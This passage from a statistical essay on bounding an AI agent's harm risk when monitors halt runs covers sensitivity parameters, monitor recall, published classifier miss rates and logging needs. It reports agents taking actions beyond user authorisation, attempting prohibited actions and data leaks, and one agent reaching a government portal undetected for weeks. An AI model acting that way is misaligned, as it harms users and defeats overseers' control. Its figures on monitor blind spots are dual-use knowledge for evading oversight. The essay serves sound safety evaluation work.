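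The procedure is the same with a copula, because K, S and G together determine the distribution of T for an episode halted at a given step. But the evaluator has to search over copula families as well as tau. If she allows tau to go up to 0.8, she would accept the 95% claim under the Clayton copula, which gives a risk of 2.0%, but reject it under the Gumbel copula, which gives 8.8%.

Neither version has the finite-sample guarantee of split conformal prediction, because the scores of halted episodes come from a model. In a large log, coverage should be close to 1 − α or higher if the model has the right form, its hazard estimates are accurate, and the true δ lies within the range. If any of these conditions fails, the bound can be anticonservative by an unknown amount, and calibrating on more imputed times won't correct it. Counting every halt as a harm needs none of these conditions, and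 the Γ method at least doesn't require the evaluator to describe when the prevented harms would have occurred.

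## Whether the strength of the dependence can be estimated

Γ, tau and δ measure different things, but in the 1,000-episode example each depends on how many of the 135 halts prevented a harm. If 90 did, Γ is 57.7, δ is about 260, and tau is between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the copula. The log doesn't show how many halts prevented a harm, so an evaluator needs another source for that number. She could compare danger's influence with that of a recorded variable, work from the monitor's error rates, compare reviewers' verdicts, or find out what would have happened in some of the halted episodes.

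### Hiding a recorded covariate

Benchmarking uses a recorded covariate as a point of comparison. The evaluator treats the covariate as if it were unrecorded, measures how much it changes the odds of a halt, and asks whether the unobserved effect of danger is likely to be stronger.

Suppose the 1,000 episodes are half database tasks and half routine edits, and the monitor halts 100 of the database tasks and 35 of the edits. The odds of a halt are 0.25 for database tasks, 0.075 for edits and 0.156 overall, so the type of task shifts the overall odds by a factor of at most 2.1. An evaluator who assumes that danger affects the odds of a halt no more than the type of task does would set Γ to 2.1. Her upper limit on the 50-step risk would be 1.3%, although the true risk is 10%.

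Hu and Westling develop benchmarking for unrecorded influences on treatment in survival studies. They compare the influence of recorded covariates with a robustness value, the smallest unrecorded influence that would overturn the conclusion. If no single covariate is an obvious comparison, the researcher can leave out random sets of covariates and see how many, on average, can be omitted before the conclusion fails. Hu and Westling claim only that this gives some insight, because the strength of the unrecorded factors may be unknown.

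For agents, the most important covariate is the monitor's own score, because an automated monitor halts on its score and everything else affects halting only through that score. In the version of the example with a flag, the odds of a halt are 9 for flagged episodes and 0.156 overall, so hiding the flag gives a factor of 57.7. This is the true Γ because every would-be harm was flagged. More generally, if danger affects halting only through the score, T can't shift the odds by more than the score does, because the chance of a halt at any given T is an average over the scores that such episodes receive.

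The monitor's score therefore gives a safe upper limit on Γ, but the limit is often too large to be useful. If the monitor halts every episode that scores above 0.9 and none that score below, this limit is infinite. Human overseers usually don't record a score. Benchmarking then requires assuming that whatever alarmed them mattered no more than the logged variables.

### From monitor error rates to Γ

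Let r be the monitor's recall, f the share of harmless episodes that it halts, and π the share of episodes that would cause harm. The monitor then halts a share p = πr + (1 − π)f of all episodes. Γ is the odds of a halt for harmful episodes divided by the odds for all of them:

Γ = [r/(1 − r)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

(Harmless episodes could in principle require a larger Γ, but they don't in any row below.)

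| Would cause harm (π) | False-alarm rate (f) | Γ at 50% recall | Γ at 90% recall | Γ at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5 | 58 | 589 |
| 1% | 5% | 17 | 145 | 1,570 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 111 | 685 | 7,040 |

Γ rises steeply with recall, and also when false alarms or dangerous episodes become rarer. The evaluator can calculate Γ for a given recall without knowing π, which she is trying to estimate, because she can read p from the log. In the 1,000-episode example, p is 13.5%, so Γ is 6.4 at 50% recall and 57.7 at 90%.

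The log also limits how high the monitor's recall can be. Ten harms got through, so a recall of 99% would mean that the monitor prevented about 990, but it halted only 135 episodes. Even if every halt prevented a harm, recall would be 135/145, or 93%.

An evaluator who trusts an estimate of recall can estimate the overall risk without Γ. Ten missed harms imply 100 would-be harms if recall is 90%, but only 50 if it is 80%, so a modest error in recall can halve the estimated risk.

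### Published error rates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode. When it introduced the mode, it tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In August 2026, it added a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt replaced by a dangerous command. It also reported tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, that used synthetic attacks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent stress test of 253 actions.

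| Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Odds of a block, r/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions | 17% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 17 |
| 1,053 staged commands | 11% | 8.1 |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% | 13 |
| 142 actions in the stress test | 81% | 0.23 |

Γ is proportional to the last column, which varies by a factor of about 70. Some of this variation comes from changes to the classifier between tests, but much of it probably comes from the choice of cases, since the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

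False alarms widen the range of Γ further. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of the real tool calls, so with a recall of 83% and few dangerous actions among those calls, Γ would be about 1,200. In the stress test, it blocked harmless and dangerous actions at nearly the same rate (19.8% and 19.0%), so Γ was about 1.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and Γ differs by a factor of four between the two ends.

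These rates are also per action, but an evaluator needs them per episode. Suppose 50 harmless actions reached the classifier in each episode and a single block ended the run. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would halt 18% of harmless episodes. In Claude Code a single block doesn't end the run, so the published rates don't determine how often halts occur.

Γ would be much lower for human overseers. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If both figures applied to the same people, Γ would be about 5. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a single Γ for a human reviewer would be too low at the start of a session or too high later.

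Recall must cover the whole system, including any later filters. GovAI, a research organisation, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those flags reach a human reviewer. According to rud.is (2026), a blog discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly half of the tokens from agent software pass through one of the monitors. A second stage then filters out false positives, leaving about 50 trajectories a week for people to read.

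This monitoring reviews transcripts after the runs end, but a system that decides in stages whether to halt a run has the same problem. If a monitor flags 95% of dangerous runs and a filter keeps 80% of those, recall is 76%. If the monitor covers only half of the dangerous runs, recall drops to 38%. The odds that a dangerous run is halted are 19 to 1 with the monitor alone, 3.2 to 1 with the filter added, and 0.6 to 1 if coverage is also halved.

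### Why recall is hard to measure

On real monitored traffic, recall is the number of harms the monitor prevented divided by the number that would have occurred without it. The log doesn't show how many harms were prevented, so recall can't be calculated from the log alone. Rerunning the monitor on the harms that occurred doesn't help, because those are the ones it missed. An evaluator who did this with the 10 harms in the example would find a recall near zero and conclude that the monitor had prevented almost nothing.

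Staged cases avoid this problem because the tester knows which ones are dangerous, but they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate shouldn't be taken as the rate on real traffic. Its data on real sessions are also a reason for caution about the staged commands. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. The automatic rate was therefore 38% of the manual rate. It would have been about 13% if the catch rates for staged commands had applied to equally risky sessions. The comparison is rough because users choose their mode and the pipeline selected the sessions.

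Developers can also test on real cases that somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude any that everyone missed. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, though the model didn't necessarily misbehave again. The new monitor caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity, but OpenAI gave no recall figure.

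If the evaluator overestimates the monitor's recall, she assumes it prevented more harms than it did, so her bound on T is too low but safe. Underestimating recall makes the agent look safer than it is. It is therefore dangerous to choose Γ using the low recall from a deliberately hard test, although such a test is a sensible precaution for someone who will rely on the monitor.

An estimate can also go out of date when the agent changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour, and the number of flags can't show which.

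### Disagreement between reviewers

Having two reviewers judge the same episodes separately can show whether something outside the log affects both reviewers' decisions. Suppose each reviewer halts 20% of episodes with identical logs. If their decisions were independent, both would halt the same episode 4% of the time. If both halt 12%, they are reacting to something that wasn't recorded. That might be danger or something harmless that both reviewers dislike, so the excess agreement is consistent with a Γ above 1 but doesn't show how large Γ is.

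Finding no excess would be better evidence, because it would suggest that Γ is close to 1. But suppose one run in 100 alarmed every reviewer and the overall halting rate stayed at 20%. If those runs were the ones about to cause harm, Γ would be infinite. Yet two reviewers would both halt 4.6% of runs instead of 4%, a difference too small for a few hundred double reviews to detect.

Disagreement between two reviewers can also help estimate recall. If their mistakes are independent, the share of one reviewer's catches that the other also caught estimates the other's recall. Anthropic's 1,053 staged commands can be used to check this method because all of them were known to be dangerous. The testers caught 143, and the classifier blocked all but 6 of those, so the method estimates the classifier's recall at 96%. Its actual recall was 89%, so the estimate of Γ would be nearly three times too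 high. The method also implies that 35 commands were missed by both the testers and the classifier, but the actual number was 110.

The method fails because some dangers are obvious to everyone and others to nobody. GovAI raises this objection to OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, since that result means little if employees notice only blatant cases.

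### Outcomes after a halt

Γ is the risk of harm among halted episodes divided by the risk among unhalted ones. The evaluator can already calculate the unhalted risk from the log, so the only other figure needed is the share of halted episodes that would have caused harm.

The easiest way to estimate the strength of the dependence is to read the halted transcripts. If one reader thinks that 90 of the 135 runs would have ended in harm and another thinks 60, the estimated risk is 10% or 7%, and Γ is 58 or 38, respectively. That is a much narrower range than the published error rates give.

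Readers can still disagree considerably about what happened in a run. When a second person recoded 22 incident reports for Bouke, the two coders agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents had coordinated, but in only 55% on whether the task was feasible within its permitted limits. Most disagreements about feasibility were over whether the report gave enough information to tell.

Readers may also mistake an attempt for a harm. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but completed them in 41%, and another in which attempts occurred in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If other safeguards would have blocked half of the 90 attempts in the example, the monitor prevented 45 harms and the true risk is 5.5%.

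Observed outcomes are better evidence. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 135 halted episodes at random and continues them in a sandbox, and 13 cause harm. The 95% confidence interval for the share of halted episodes that would cause harm is about 41% to 85%, which gives a Γ between 35 and 73 and a 50-step risk between 6.5% and 12.4%. These ranges do not include uncertainty about the 10 observed harms, and they are valid only if the sandbox is realistic. The episodes must be picked at random, so runs that users chose to resume cannot be used instead.

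If flagged runs keep going until staff decide what to do, the evaluator can see how often they cause harm in the meantime without deliberately continuing any of them. For example, if 120 flagged runs each continue for 5 steps and 6 cause harm, the hazard is about 1% per step. If comparable unflagged runs have a hazard of 0.02%, δ is about 50. This estimate covers only the first few steps after a flag, and it will be too low if staff stop the worst runs fastest.

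### What published evaluations record

An outsider can rarely estimate the strength of the dependence from published data. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 released step-by-step trajectories, and 6 of those released them only in part. Only 23 distinguished, at least partly, between actions that the environment blocked and actions that took effect.

No evaluation recorded everything his model requires. The closest, a study of reasoning effort with 840 trajectories, separated budget exhaustion from failure and recorded both attempted and completed violations, but it had no category for an agent that stopped safely.

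Some of these counts depend on judgement. A second coder coded a sample and agreed with the first only 73% to 77% of the time on whether evaluations distinguished blocked attempts, distinguished running out of budget, or released trajectories. If every unclear answer were resolved the other way, the number of evaluations that did not separate running out of budget from failure would rise from 79 to 90, but Bouke found that none of his conclusions would change.

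He proposes a minimum log with one row per attempt, which records the event, the budget, whether a monitor only observed the run or ended it, and what followed any escape. His model treats a halt as an outcome, so it doesn't need the monitor's score or threshold and the log has no field for either, but an evaluator who wants a bound on T needs more than this log records.

| Record | Why the evaluator needs it |
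|---|---|
| Time of the alarm and time of the halt | To place the censoring correctly and measure harm during the delay |
| Who or what halted the run | To treat monitors, reviewers, users and budgets differently |
| Score at every step, and the threshold | To calculate censoring weights, check positivity and benchmark Γ |
| Stated reason | To separate suspicion from a user who already had what she wanted |
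| Material that the overseer saw | To rerun the decision and check whether the log explains it |
| Any harm found later | To avoid counting a harmful run as clean |

The methods compare halted and unhalted runs, so they need the scores and the material the overseer received for both. This material can be narrow. Claude Code's classifier originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic has since added facts such as whether a code repository is public, so a log with only the original inputs could no longer be used to reproduce the classifier's decisions.

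The stated reason for a halt should also record how certain the overseer was, since under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, some halts happen only because nobody could rule out danger in time.

Later harms can go undetected for weeks. According to Bouke, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected it on 11 August. An evaluator who closed her log in July would have recorded that run as harmless.

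### Whether a chosen Γ supports a guarantee

One argument for the word "guarantee" is that the theorem of Jin and colleagues holds exactly if the true Γ is within the chosen limit and the evaluator knows the halting probabilities. Ordinary conformal prediction also depends on a condition, that old and new episodes are exchangeable, and people still call its result a guarantee. A stated Γ at least gives readers a number to dispute. They can also ignore the evaluator's choice and compare the tipping point with their own value.

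Critics can reply that the two conditions, exchangeability and a large enough Γ, are very different in practice. An evaluator can make exchangeability plausible by sampling episodes at random from the same pool, and if it fails after release, too many early harms may reveal the problem. But monitoring more episodes can't show that Γ was too small, because the monitor prevents the harms that would prove it. Bouke is stricter about his own limit on an agent's budget, which depends on a constant-hazard model. He calls it a conditional bound, "not a guarantee".

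The critics have the better case when Γ comes from judgement alone. Published tests of a single classifier can support values from about 1 to over 1,000, so "95% guaranteed" would suggest false precision. "At most 5% if Γ is no more than 60" is accurate, and the condition should be in the same sentence as the percentage.

A Γ based on a random sample of halted episodes is better justified. In the simple case without covariates, suppose the evaluator uses an upper limit for Γ that has at most a 5% chance of being too low, and a bound with α = 0.05. The total probability that harm comes before the bound is then at most 10%, provided that the continued runs behave in the sandbox as they would have outside it.
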